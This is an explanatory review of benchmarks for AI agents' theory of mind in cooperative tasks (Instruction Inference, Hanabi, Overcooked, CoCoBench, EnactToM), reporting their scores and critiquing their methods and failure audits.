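There are 20 scenarios on 16 grids. Saad and colleagues based the instructions on the ideas of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Listeners look for a hidden meaning when a speaker seems to fall short. Six instructions are incomplete, like the request for the red key. Another six are ambiguous, such as a request to unlock "the blue door there" when there are two blue doors. The other eight are supposed to be clear.

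The researchers tested three older models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, with two prompts. The plain prompt explained the rules and walked through two solved problems. The detailed prompt gave seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and added extra rules. Under one of these rules, the model had to infer which gem the principal wanted and make sure the principal could reach it, even if the instruction was unclear.

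They also recruited 52 students, who each took the agent's role in ten scenarios. The students received much the same information as was in the plain prompt, but with animations instead of written grids. Most scenarios took 10 to 15 minutes.

| | Goal recognised | Own actions feasible | Own actions optimal | Whole plan feasible | Whole plan optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 71.2 |
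| GPT-4o, plain | 50.0 | 78.8 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 85.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | 60.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, detailed | 80.0 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, plain | 5.0 | 60.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, detailed | 30.0 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 30.0 |

All figures are percentages. "Own actions" are what the agent does, while the "whole plan" also includes the principal's next steps. A feasible action is one that the grid allows, but feasibility scores also fall if the agent leaves out something necessary, for example by fetching only the red key. A whole plan counts as optimal only if its steps are in the correct order.

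Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people with the detailed prompt. None of the differences between those two models and the students was statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show that the models and students are equally good. Each model attempted each scenario only once per prompt, so a single scenario changes its score for goals or optimal plans by five points. GPT-4o's lead over the students in recognising goals amounts to about one scenario.

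The comparison isn't quite fair either, because the students did not get the seven examples or the extra rules. With the plain prompt, the closest to what the students had, GPT-4o recognised the goal in 10 of 20 scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, compared with an average of about 16 for the students. GPT-4o's shortfall was statistically significant, and DeepSeek-R1's narrowly missed significance at the usual threshold. The detailed prompt may have improved the models' reasoning, or it may simply have told them that doing what the principal asked was not enough.

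### From the goal to the plan

Instruction Inference scores the goal and the plan separately, which gives a rough idea of how often a model recognises what a partner wants but fails to act on it. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o recognised 10 goals but wrote only 5 optimal plans, so its plan fell short in at least half of the scenarios where it had recognised the goal. With the detailed prompt, it recognised 17 goals and wrote 15 optimal plans. Gemma-3-27B had trouble recognising the goals in the first place, identifying 6 at best and writing 6 optimal plans.

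Some planning failures are unrelated to inferring the principal's mental state. In one scenario, the principal asks for "a red key for this door", but there are two red doors on the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 identified the need for a second key but misread the map. It brought only the nearest key, and its explanation incorrectly stated that walls blocked the way to the other.

Scores did not consistently fall as the grids became more obstructed. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o wrote optimal plans for 7 of the 10 moderately obstructed grids and 7 of the 8 highly obstructed ones. Finding a route was probably not the main difficulty, though the groups are too small to rule it out.

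Some students lost marks because they chose the right key but did not mention that the principal would then unlock the door and pick up the gem. They may have thought these steps were too obvious to write down. Such omissions may explain part of the difference between the students' scores of 86.2% for their own actions and 71.2% for the whole plan.

The labels for the instructions are also questionable. The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear, and their scores imply that, with the plain prompt, none of them called any of the eight "clear" instructions clear. GPT-4o called all 20 unclear. Saad and colleagues treat these answers as errors that harmed the models' performance. But by their own description, 17 of the 20 scenarios require the agent to infer a goal that the principal has not stated, so at least five of the "clear" instructions do too, and a model could reasonably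 call those unclear. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o still misclassified five of the eight "clear" instructions, yet did better than any other model at the task itself.

### Goals without false beliefs

Instruction Inference comes closer to functional theory of mind than plan acquisition does, because the agent has to choose what to do for a partner. However, the agent gives only a single written answer, which two annotators scored, and the principal never reacts to what the agent does. The agent also can't ask "Which blue door?", although for a real assistant asking would often be better than guessing.

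The two tests also cover different mental states. In MindCraft's plans, the players want the same thing but know different recipes. On the grid, the agent has to infer what the principal wants, but has no reason to think the principal is wrong about where anything is. Saad and colleagues left out instructions based on false information, such as a request for something impossible, because they considered these closer to deception than to cooperation. But an honest partner can also make such a request, for example by asking for the red key from the far room without having seen that it has moved. A helpful agent would then need to know whether to fetch the key from its new place, explain what happened, or both.

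## Why good teamwork scores need not show theory of mind

Unlike Instruction Inference, many benchmarks let two or more agents carry out a whole task together and score the result. A team can score well on these benchmarks even when none of its members has any idea what the others believe, although an agent that misjudges its partner should get in the way or repeat work, which should lower the team's score.

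### Five benchmarks that score the team

In Overcooked, a task based on a video game, two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup onto a plate and deliver it.

Researchers often use Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, to study cooperation, although it is not an embodied task. The team has to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the colour or number of another player's cards, plays a card or discards one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

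The other three benchmarks take place in simulated homes.

| Benchmark | Task | Score | Do partners hold different information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cook and deliver soups | Usually 20 points per soup | No, both see the whole kitchen |
| Hanabi | Stack cards in order | Cards stacked, up to 25 | Yes, about each player's own cards |
| Watch-And-Help | Watch someone do a chore, then help them do it in another home | Success and time saved | Yes, the helper has to infer the goal |
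| C-WAH | Do a chore with a partner who can send and receive messages | Steps needed to finish | Yes, about where objects are, but both know the goal |
| PARTNR | Carry out a written household instruction together | Share of requirements met, and overall success | Yes, when each agent has only its own view |

Different information makes theory of mind useful, but the score doesn't show whether the team used it.

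### A code instead of a theory

Hanabi seems to require theory of mind. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team has too few hints to identify every card it needs, so players must also work out why a teammate gave a particular hint.

Experienced players do this with a move called the finesse. Suppose the team next needs the white 2 and the red 1. Player 0 tells Player 2, "You have a 2." Player 2 assumes it is the white 2 and plans to play it, but it is actually the red 2. Player 1, whose turn comes first, foresees the mistake and wonders why Player 0 would cause it. The best explanation is that Player 1 holds the red 1. Player 1 plays it, which makes the red 2 playable. Player 0 has deliberately given one partner a false belief and relied on another to notice.

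A program called HatBot does well without any of this. In a five-player game, everyone holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible actions. HatBot chooses the best action for each of its four partners. Suppose these are actions 3, 5, 6 and 1. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives the type of hint that stands for 7. The first partner can see the other three partners' hands and works out that their numbers are 5, 6 and 1. These add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the first partner's own number must be 7 − 4 = 3.

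HatBot averages 22.56 points with five players. A related program, which encodes information about the cards themselves, averages 24.89 and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. The players must account for what their partners can see and rely on everyone following the code, but they never have to infer what anyone believes or intends.

The code works less well with fewer players. In the two-player game, the second program averages 19.45, while a learning program that explicitly tracks what the players can infer about the cards averages 23.92. Tracking beliefs therefore seems to help in Hanabi, but a high score could come from either method.

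Agents can also develop codes on their own through self-play, in which they train with copies of themselves. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) added several recipes to Overcooked and let only one chef see which one to cook. The trained chefs often signalled the recipe by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. This works as long as both chefs learned the same signal.

### What a new partner reveals

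Cross-play tests this by pairing agents that trained separately. When Bard and colleagues mixed Hanabi agents from different training runs, the teams scored only slightly above zero. Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent watch ten games between its future teammates before it joins them, so that it has some evidence of how they play.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller drop for one Hanabi program, which scored 23.7 with its usual partner but 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar ones. GPT-4-turbo, now a very old model, scored 13.7 with a copy of itself and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two partners. Nobody had trained it to play with its copy, so it had no private code that a new partner wouldn't know. Each pairing played only three games, so the small differences mean little.

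Cross-play scores can also drop when agents' codes are compatible. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button turns on one of two light bulbs, and Bob can work out which animal she saw from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. This rule would work with any Alice, but agents that trained in pairs learned only the bulbs their own partner used, and failed with other partners.

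The researchers suspected that the same thing happened in Overcooked. They saved situations from games between different agents and used them as starting points for further training. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they could not develop new signals with other agents.

| Kitchen | Usual training: own partner | Usual training: new partners | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: new partners |
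|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to explain. In the other three, varied starting points removed much of the gap, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. That conclusion is a little strong, because gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The saved situations also came from games between agents in the same group that the researchers later tested together, so the partners were not complete strangers. Still, most of the apparent failure to understand a partner was a failure to handle unfamiliar situations, such as an onion in an unusual place.

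Hiding the recipe makes the problem harder. In one such kitchen, teams fell from 154 points with their usual partner to −55 with new ones, and training from varied starting points raised the score with new partners only to −17. Another kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, has no button for revealing the recipe and gives no feedback on deliveries, so the second chef has to learn what to cook by watching the first. Agents with the usual training fell from 172 to 36 with new partners there, but those trained from varied starting points scored 112.

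*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same kitchen and notes that the most useful clues are the ingredients the partner carries and puts in the pot. The second chef could therefore do well by using the same ingredients. This would be a sensible response to the partner's knowledge, but the chef would not need any idea of what the partner knows.

### Shortcuts that work with anyone

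Cross-play is good at exposing private codes, but some shortcuts, such as a fixed division of labour, work just as well with a new partner. In Forced Coordination, one chef can reach the onions and plates, and the other can reach the pots and the delivery point. This layout fixes each chef's role, which helps explain how agents could score 193 with new partners without a model of them.

General rules of good teamwork can have a similar effect. In *LLawCo*, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) had language models analyze their failures and write rules such as "Wait for partner" and "Talk when necessary". After the models were trained on successful runs that followed the rules, their success rate on a version of PARTNR with messages was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. Some rules may encourage an agent to reason about its partner, but an agent could follow "Wait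 for partner" without tracking what its partner was doing.

An agent can also respond to the objects it sees. In Overcooked, a pot with two onions needs a third, whoever put in the first two. Agashe and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo a written list of what each chef was holding, how far away everything was and what each pot contained. It outscored agents trained for the game in three of the five kitchens. In Hanabi, where players can tell much less about what to do from the cards on the table, it scored 13.3, compared with about 24 for the trained programs.

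Teams can also do better by sharing all their information. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running a team of household robots. When one model received all the robots' observations and chose all their actions, the teams completed 48.0% of tasks. When each robot chose for itself, they completed 39.6% with a shared message channel and 36.7% without one. The single model did not need to infer what a partner knew, because it already had every robot's observations. EnactToM blocks this shortcut by limiting what agents can see and tell each other.

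Finally, one agent can do nearly everything. Some of CoCoBench's chores, such as putting several objects away, don't need a team at all, so Chen and colleagues compare the time taken with that of a reference schedule that divides the work well:

Allocation score = min(1, reference time ÷ actual time)

Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89.4% of these chores, but that success rate doesn't show how much time its teams lost or why. Their average allocation score was only 0.48, and they typically took about twice as long as necessary. We would expect this if one robot in each pair did all the work while the other stood idle, but repeated work or long waits could produce the same score.

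### Adding a model of the partner

A more direct test is to give an agent a model of its partner and see whether the team improves. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) did this in a game based on Overcooked. The basic agent chose among the jobs that needed doing, preferring valuable ones close by. A second agent used inverse planning to infer from its partner's last move which job the partner had chosen. If both had chosen the same job and the partner was closer, the second agent picked another.

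The researchers recruited 111 people. Of these, 27 played with the basic agent, 28 with the agent that modelled its partner, and 56 in pairs with no talking or gestures. Everyone cooked for 500 time steps in each of five kitchens.

| Comparison | Average gain per kitchen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a modelling agent, instead of a basic one | 121.8 points | 69.7 to 173.9 |
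| Two modelling agents, instead of one of each | 60.9 points | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| One of each, instead of two basic agents | 26.8 points | 16.5 to 37.1 |

A dish earned 150 points if the team served it immediately and lost a point for each time step of delay. With a human partner, modelling therefore added slightly less than the value of one promptly served dish per kitchen, and pairs of people still scored highest.

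The benefit was largest in kitchens where the jobs were far apart, because walking to a job that a partner was about to do wasted more time. The relative benefit was much smaller in two kitchens that gave each player different advantages, although Lim and colleagues had expected the model to help there too.

This is good evidence that the game rewards anticipating a partner, but not that it requires theory of mind, since teams of two basic agents also served dishes. The agents' modelling of their partners was also very simple. Lim and colleagues note that, because every agent gets the same reward for a job, their rule amounts to comparing distances, so an agent leaves a job to a partner who has the same job in mind and is closer. They did not test an agent that left jobs to whoever was closer without inferring anyone's intentions. The agents also couldn't learn anything about false beliefs,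 because both players saw the whole kitchen.

### How deeply should an agent think?

If modelling a partner helps, modelling the partner's model of you might help more. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that what matters is how the two agents' depths of reasoning fit together. They number the depths like this:

- A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings.
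- A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, and chooses the best response to what such a partner would do.
- A depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

These depths count layers of predicted actions, unlike epistemic depth, which counts layers of knowledge.

In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B and earn 5 points only if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. A depth-0 player sees the partner's A and switches to B. A depth-1 player expects that switch and stays with A, so the two succeed. Two depth-0 players both switch and fail again. Two depth-1 players also fail, because each stays with A and waits for the other to switch. In a version where players remembered only the last round, pairs whose depths differed by one scored the full 75 points over 15 rounds, and all other pairs scored zero.

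Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in Overcooked, using the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Pairs had 100 time steps to finish, and each failure counted as 100 steps. Pairs whose depths differed by one averaged 44 to 51 steps, and the other pairs averaged 84 to 100.

Their adaptive agent estimates whether its partner is at depth 0, 1 or 2. At each step, it predicts what a partner at each depth would do, then compares the predictions with the partner's actual action. In one version, all three depths start with a weight of 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies that depth's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If only the depth-1 prediction is wrong on the first step, the weights become 1, 0.37 and 1. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of about 42%, 16% and 42%. The agent picks a depth according to these probabilities and responds to the action predicted for that depth. A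 second version always uses the depth with the fewest wrong predictions.

The adaptive agent worked well with partners of every fixed depth. Its second version scored zero when paired with a copy of itself in the game of A and B, because both copies kept adjusting in the same way. The first version scored 68.2 because its random choices eventually broke the deadlock.

When Mu and colleagues paired different types of agents in Overcooked, the advantage over agents without a partner model was small.

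| Agent | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, trusting the best depth so far | 48.1 |
| Trained with a population of other agents | 49.1 |
| Adaptive, choosing by probability | 49.2 |
| Simple planner | 54.1 |
| Fixed at depth 1 | 56.0 |
| Fixed at depth 2 | 60.4 |
| Fixed at depth 0 | 64.6 |

The second agent in the table learned by trial and error and has no explicit model of its partner, yet it finished only one step behind the best adaptive agent. Even the simple planner beat all three fixed-depth language-model agents.

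The deadlocks also depended on the set-up. Mu and colleagues made the kitchen symmetrical, so two similar agents would tend to get in each other's way. A convention such as "the first player goes first" would have solved this without reasoning about the partner. In a three-option variation of the simple game, some mismatched pairs outscored matched ones. The researchers had also made the model's choices more random, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Matching a partner's depth therefore helps in some situations, but these tasks do not require it.

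### What would perfect knowledge be worth?

In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an agent could gain from modelling its partner. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict a compressed form of its partner's reasoning before acting. They also tested a version that was given the partner's actual intention and next action.

| Partner information in Overcooked | Average score |
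|---|---|
| None | 94.7 |
| Mu and colleagues' adaptive method | 98.9 |
| Learned prediction of the partner's reasoning | 106.7 |
| The partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Perfect information raised the score by 23 points, or 24%, so understanding a partner clearly helps. But an agent with no information about the partner's thoughts already got 80% of the highest score in the table.

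Changing the partner raised the team's score much more than training the agent did. Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged about 96 points with a copy of itself and 167 with GPT-5.4. Training it to predict its partner's reasoning added another 17 points with GPT-5.4. If a benchmark reported only the team's score, readers could easily credit the agent with theory of mind when the gain came from a more capable partner.

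Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore also asked the agent separate questions about its partner. Their training raised accuracy on the partner's next action from 55.3% to 64.0%, on what the partner was trying to do from 53.0% to 62.3%, and on what the partner thought the agent was trying to do from 41.7% to 52.3%. Guessing would score 16.7%. Teamwork also improved, and the two results together are more informative than either alone.

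### Splitting teamwork into parts

LLM-Coordination also tests knowledge of the partner separately from other abilities. Agashe and colleagues chose 66 situations from Overcooked, Hanabi and two games about chasing or escaping an opponent, then wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. The first is about the environment, such as how many more onions a pot needs. The second is about what the partner intends or needs to know, and the third is about the best next action.

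The best model, GPT-4-turbo, answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly but less than 40% of the planning questions, with its score on questions about its partner in between. This suggests that planning was a bigger obstacle than understanding the partner, at least for a model of that age. The partner questions can also be easier than they sound. For example, "What action does my partner intend to take?" may have an obvious answer if the partner is standing beside an onion and the pot needs one.

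The researchers also removed a step in which GPT-4-turbo interpreted its partner's behaviour before acting. Its Hanabi score fell from 13.3 to 10.3. Its success rate in the escape game fell from 83% to 50%, probably from five successes in six attempts to three.

The Hanabi result is hard to attribute to theory of mind. The model's instructions already listed what the partner could know about each of its own cards, so the model didn't have to work this out. In the extra step, the model also had to judge which hint would help the partner most. This gave it a second chance to plan its move, which could have raised the score even if its understanding of the partner stayed the same.

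CoCoBench divides teamwork differently. Its 897 household tasks each test one of four things: sharing out chores, doing steps in the right order, taking turns with a tool such as a knife, and passing objects through a shared spot. Besides success, each task has its own coordination score from 0 to 1. For passing objects, it is:

Handoff score = 1 − min(1, (overflows + waits) ÷ successful handoffs)

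If a team passes along ten objects, overfills the shared table once, and leaves a robot waiting beside an empty table twice, it scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The table gives the success rate and then the coordination score for some of the models.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cosmos3-Nano-16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing chores | 57.3%, 0.63 | 38.1%, 0.50 | 89.4%, 0.48 | 79.8%, 0.89 |
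| Order of steps | 90.2%, 0.96 | 94.7%, 1.00 | 47.1%, 0.71 | 37.8%, 0.64 |
| Taking turns | 96.5%, 1.00 | 93.9%, 0.99 | 75.7%, 0.93 | 1.7%, 0.86 |
| Passing objects | 94.2%, 0.99 | 85.7%, 0.99 | 40.6%, 0.70 | 0.9%, 0.44 |

A single score would not describe these models well, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was much better than Claude Opus 4.8 at finishing shared chores but much worse at passing objects. Coordination scores also need to be read alongside success rates, because a team can avoid conflicts over a shared knife without slicing much food. Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 for taking turns while completing almost none of the tasks.

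These scores can show where teamwork broke down, but they don't measure theory of mind. In the main test, one model received every robot's observations and controlled the whole team, so there was no separate partner to understand. Even with separate agents, a robot might grab the knife at the wrong moment because it predicted its partner's plan incorrectly, or because it predicted the plan correctly but didn't take it into account.

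### When the outcome is enough

If two household robots can set the table by sharing all their observations, which is what their buyers want, it would make no sense to have them guess what each other knows. Private codes are also fine if the team never changes, and experienced Hanabi players likewise learn conventions to help their team. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a rough idea of a partner's intentions is often enough, and that too much detail can get in the way. Modeling a partner more accurately is of little practical use if it never changes what the agent does.

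This is a good reason to keep measuring team success, as long as the test resembles the job. A robot that will work with people should be tested with people, who won't know its codes and can't send it everything they see. The score should also count the partner's wasted time, since a person who had to keep stepping out of the robot's way may not care that it finished its chores.

An average can still hide the cases where a partner's beliefs matter most. If A fails to mention that the mug has moved, B loses a few seconds looking in the cupboard. If A fails to mention that a pan is hot, B may pick it up. A robot could complete hundreds of ordinary chores before a mistake like that noticeably lowered its success rate.

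## Scoring what agents do with a partner's beliefs

A benchmark needs tasks in which one agent knows something its partner needs and can't see, to catch the mistakes that a team's average score hides. Juneja and colleagues built EnactToM from 300 such tasks in simulated 3D homes. It scores whether the agents finish the job, and the agents then answer questions about what their partners know.

### Secrets, closed rooms and very few messages

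Most of the tasks (220) have three agents, 78 have two, and the other two have more. All agents read the same general description, such as "reset the house for inspection". The details are in private secrets. One agent may learn which cabinet has to end up open, another which room it can't enter, and another that it can send only two messages. The secrets never include instructions for using this information.

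In every task, some agents cannot enter certain rooms, and messages are limited. In 57% of tasks, agents can write only to certain partners, so a fact may have to pass through a third agent. Some homes contain awkward devices, such as a switch that controls something in another room. In half of the tasks, the agents share a single goal, and in the other half each may also have a private aim.

An AI coding agent writes the tasks, starting with the goal as a formula and then adding a description and secrets to match. Two language models grade each draft, for instance on whether every agent is needed. The agents then attempt the task in a trial run where they can all read every secret. If they still fail, the task is rejected, because the difficulty must lie in finding or handling objects. When Juneja and colleagues left out this check, 51% of the tasks were unsolvable even with full information.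 In the real test, agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the trial, with an average of about 19 turns.

The check shows that at least one model could do the task once it knew everything, but not that each tested model could. The paper gives no scores with the secrets revealed for the seven models it compares. Revealing the secrets removes the need to think about partners, but it also means the agents no longer have to write useful messages, wait for replies or decide what to do in the meantime.

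### A goal with two layers of knowledge

In one of the paper's examples, Agent 1 is in a room with a bowl and a table and can send Agent 0 two messages. The goal has three parts, joined by ∧, which means "and":

On(bowl, table) ∧ K₀(K₁(On(bowl, table))) ∧ Open(cabinet)

The bowl must be on the table, Agent 0 must know that Agent 1 knows it is there, and the cabinet must be open. The second condition nests one knowledge operator (K) inside another, so the epistemic depth is 2.

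Ordinary planning software can't read K, so a program turns each layer of knowledge into a simple fact that is either true or false. It also adds two kinds of step that can make these facts true. An agent in the right room can observe something, and an agent with a message left can inform a partner. The software then searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal, such as this one:

| Step | What happens | What becomes true | Messages left |
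|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table | On(bowl, table) | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 1 sees the bowl there | K₁(On(bowl, table)) | 2 |
| 3 | Agent 1 tells Agent 0 where the bowl is | K₀(On(bowl, table)) | 1 |
| 4 | Agent 1 tells Agent 0 that it knows this | K₀(K₁(On(bowl, table))) | 0 |
| 5 | Agent 0 opens the cabinet | Open(cabinet) | 0 |

Two people would need only one message, because a listener who hears "I've put the bowl on the table" learns both where the bowl is and that the speaker knows it. The extra step is harmless because the software only has to show that a solution exists, and the tested agents never see its plan.

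More seriously, the team's success depends only on the physical parts of the goal. Steps 1 and 5 would be enough here, so two agents who each knew their own job could pass without communicating. The part with the K's is used only for a question asked afterwards.

Juneja and colleagues try to prevent this in the actual tasks. They instruct the coding agent to make at least one physical action depend on something another agent knows, and to check whether the team could succeed without messages. But an agent choosing between two cabinets can still guess, and a correct guess counts as a success.

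The goals are at depth 1 in 112 tasks, depth 2 in 79 and depth 3 in 109. At depth 1, an agent only has to learn a fact. In 49 of the 50 tasks the researchers checked by hand, the agent that needed to know something couldn't observe it directly and had to be told. In 16 of those 49, one direct message would be enough.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each model tries each task three times. If it has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, the probabilities are:

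At least one success = 1 − (1 − p)³  
Three successes = p³

A model that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 6% chance of succeeding in all three. Juneja and colleagues emphasise the second measure because "a one-in-three success is luck, not ToM".

Requiring three successes filters out most lucky guesses, but it also lowers scores for every other kind of unreliability. A model that always knows what its partner needs but sometimes fails to find the right cupboard will score badly. When success rates are low, the measure no longer distinguishes between models because their scores are all near zero. A model that succeeds 8% of the time would succeed three times in a row on only about 1 task in 2,000.

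### Seven models, two sets of tasks

The benchmark has a standard set of tasks and a hard set. The table gives percentages, averaged over all runs except in the column for at least one success in three runs. An asterisk marks a model with missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures.

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: beliefs right | Hard: task done | Hard: done at least once in three | Hard: beliefs right |
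|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 15.0 | 45.0 |

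On the hard tasks, no model succeeded in all three runs of any task, while the models answered the belief questions correctly 45.0% of the time. Juneja and colleagues conclude from these two figures that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

The comparison exaggerates the gap on the hard tasks because it sets the strictest measure of acting against an average for reporting, but the gap is large even when both are measured the same way. The averages are 5.2% for acting and 45.0% for reporting. If we require three successes for both, the figures are 0% and 16.4%.

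On the standard tasks, there is no overall gap between finishing tasks and answering belief questions. The two Gemini models finished tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly, o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. Gemini-Flash finished 22.5% of these tasks in all three runs. An agent can evidently do its share of a job without being able to say what its partner knows, much as one model in the rock-paper-scissors experiments played well but predicted badly.

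The models also found the belief questions easier on the hard tasks. Among the four models without missing runs, belief scores were about 24 points higher on the hard set than on the other set, while task completion scores were about 23 points lower. So about half of the gap between the two scores on the hard tasks comes from better answers rather than worse teamwork. One possible reason is that when agents tell each other very little, "my partner doesn't know" is often the right answer. The published results don't show whether this happened.

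The missing runs matter most for DeepSeek-v3.2, which has the lowest teamwork score on the standard tasks and the highest on the hard ones. Its 0.0% belief score on the standard tasks more likely reflects missing or unusable answers than complete ignorance.

### Forty tasks

The paper describes 150 tasks in each set, but the percentages fit far fewer tasks. Gemini-Pro finished 53.0% of the cooperative runs and 22.2% of those with private aims, which match 35 out of 66 and 12 out of 54. At three runs per task, that makes 22 cooperative tasks and 18 with private aims, or 40 in all. The other results fit the same numbers, and so do the standard errors. The 39.2% figure has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is what 120 runs would give. Three runs of each of 150 tasks, or 450 runs, would give about 2.3.

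A model that could reliably solve as many as 7% of such tasks might still score zero on a set of 40. The Gemini models scored 12 and 15 points higher on acting than on reporting. These gaps are about 2 and 2.5 times their standard errors, so they are suggestive but not conclusive. The gaps on the hard tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

None of the seven models is among the strongest available in December 2026. Juneja and colleagues' code repository lists no scores for newer models, so nobody can tell from published results whether the gap has closed.

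### How the hard tasks became hard

The coding agent gets existing tasks as examples when it writes new ones. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed make up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. According to an appendix, a new task normally enters the benchmark only if the target model fails it with the secrets hidden and passes it with them revealed.

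Low scores are partly built into a set of tasks selected because models failed them, so the hard set can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail each other in an ordinary home. But the failures are not limited to the models used to write the tasks. Gemini-Flash wasn't one of them, and its score still fell from 42.5% to 4.2%.

It is less clear what the hard tasks have in common. Juneja and colleagues found that models did badly at every depth of knowledge, and that the hard tasks do not simply have more layers of it. These tasks may require better judgement about partners, or they may just involve more objects and longer sequences of steps, which would also defeat an agent that understood its partners perfectly.

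### What went wrong in 40 failures

The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to what they call epistemic coordination breakdowns, meaning failures to track or pass on who knew what.

In one run, three agents had to put a picture frame on a certain kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew which cabinet but couldn't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew the frame was in a closet, which it couldn't enter. Agent 2 could go to both places but knew neither fact. Agent 0 spent the first four turns searching for the frame and a phone stand, and sent no messages. On turn 5, Agent 1 guessed which cabinet it was and told Agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 2 did so on turn 10. Agent 0 named the right cabinet on turn 16, when its partners had no messages left and the run was nearly over.

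The example is convincing because Agent 0 had the decisive fact from the start and only had to realise that the others lacked it. Agent 1 was also at fault for guessing when it could have asked. If its guess had been correct, the run would have counted as a success, although no agent would have reasoned any better.

The audit classifies 7 failures as withheld information of this kind, 8 as broken chains of knowledge and 4 as wasted messages. It gives no separate counts for the last two groups, ignoring what a partner can't do and mishandling private aims. Together, these two groups would account for the other 18 failures if no run belongs to more than one group.

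Some of these failures have little to do with modelling a partner. In one, an agent that could write only to Agent 1 tried to write to Agent 0, received an error message stating the rule, and later tried again. The second attempt was a failure to follow an instruction. Between the two attempts, the agent told Agent 1 about a chest, but it never mentioned the table that mattered, which may have been a misjudgement of what Agent 1 needed.

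In the main example of a broken chain, an agent opened a fridge but didn't tell anyone. The fridge was open, as the goal required, so the silence could have hurt the team only if a teammate's next action depended on knowing about it. In its last message, the agent was still looking for a bottle, which may be the real reason the team failed.

The examples with private aims are the most doubtful. In one, the team had to leave a fridge open, but two agents had secret instructions to get it closed. Both disclosed this aim in their first messages. The audit counts the disclosure as a failure, because partners who know about a private aim can block it. Outside a game, we would usually want an AI agent to tell its partners about a conflict like this. The paper also says that private aims don't directly conflict with the shared goal, which doesn't fit an instruction to close a fridge that has to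 stay open.

The audit is good evidence that dropped objects and wrong turns didn't cause most of the failures. The figure of 37 out of 40 is best read as an upper limit on failures caused by misjudging a partner's mind.

### Which belief, and when?

The belief questions come at the end of a run, when an agent can no longer act on the answers. This avoids giving it a hint while it is deciding what to do, but the answers then describe its beliefs at the end of the run rather than at the time of the decision. In the run with the picture frame, it mattered on turn 1 whether anyone else knew the right cabinet. Agent 0 had apparently worked out by turn 16 that no one else did, so it could have given a perfect answer at the end. A correct answer would not show that it had known in time and failed to act.

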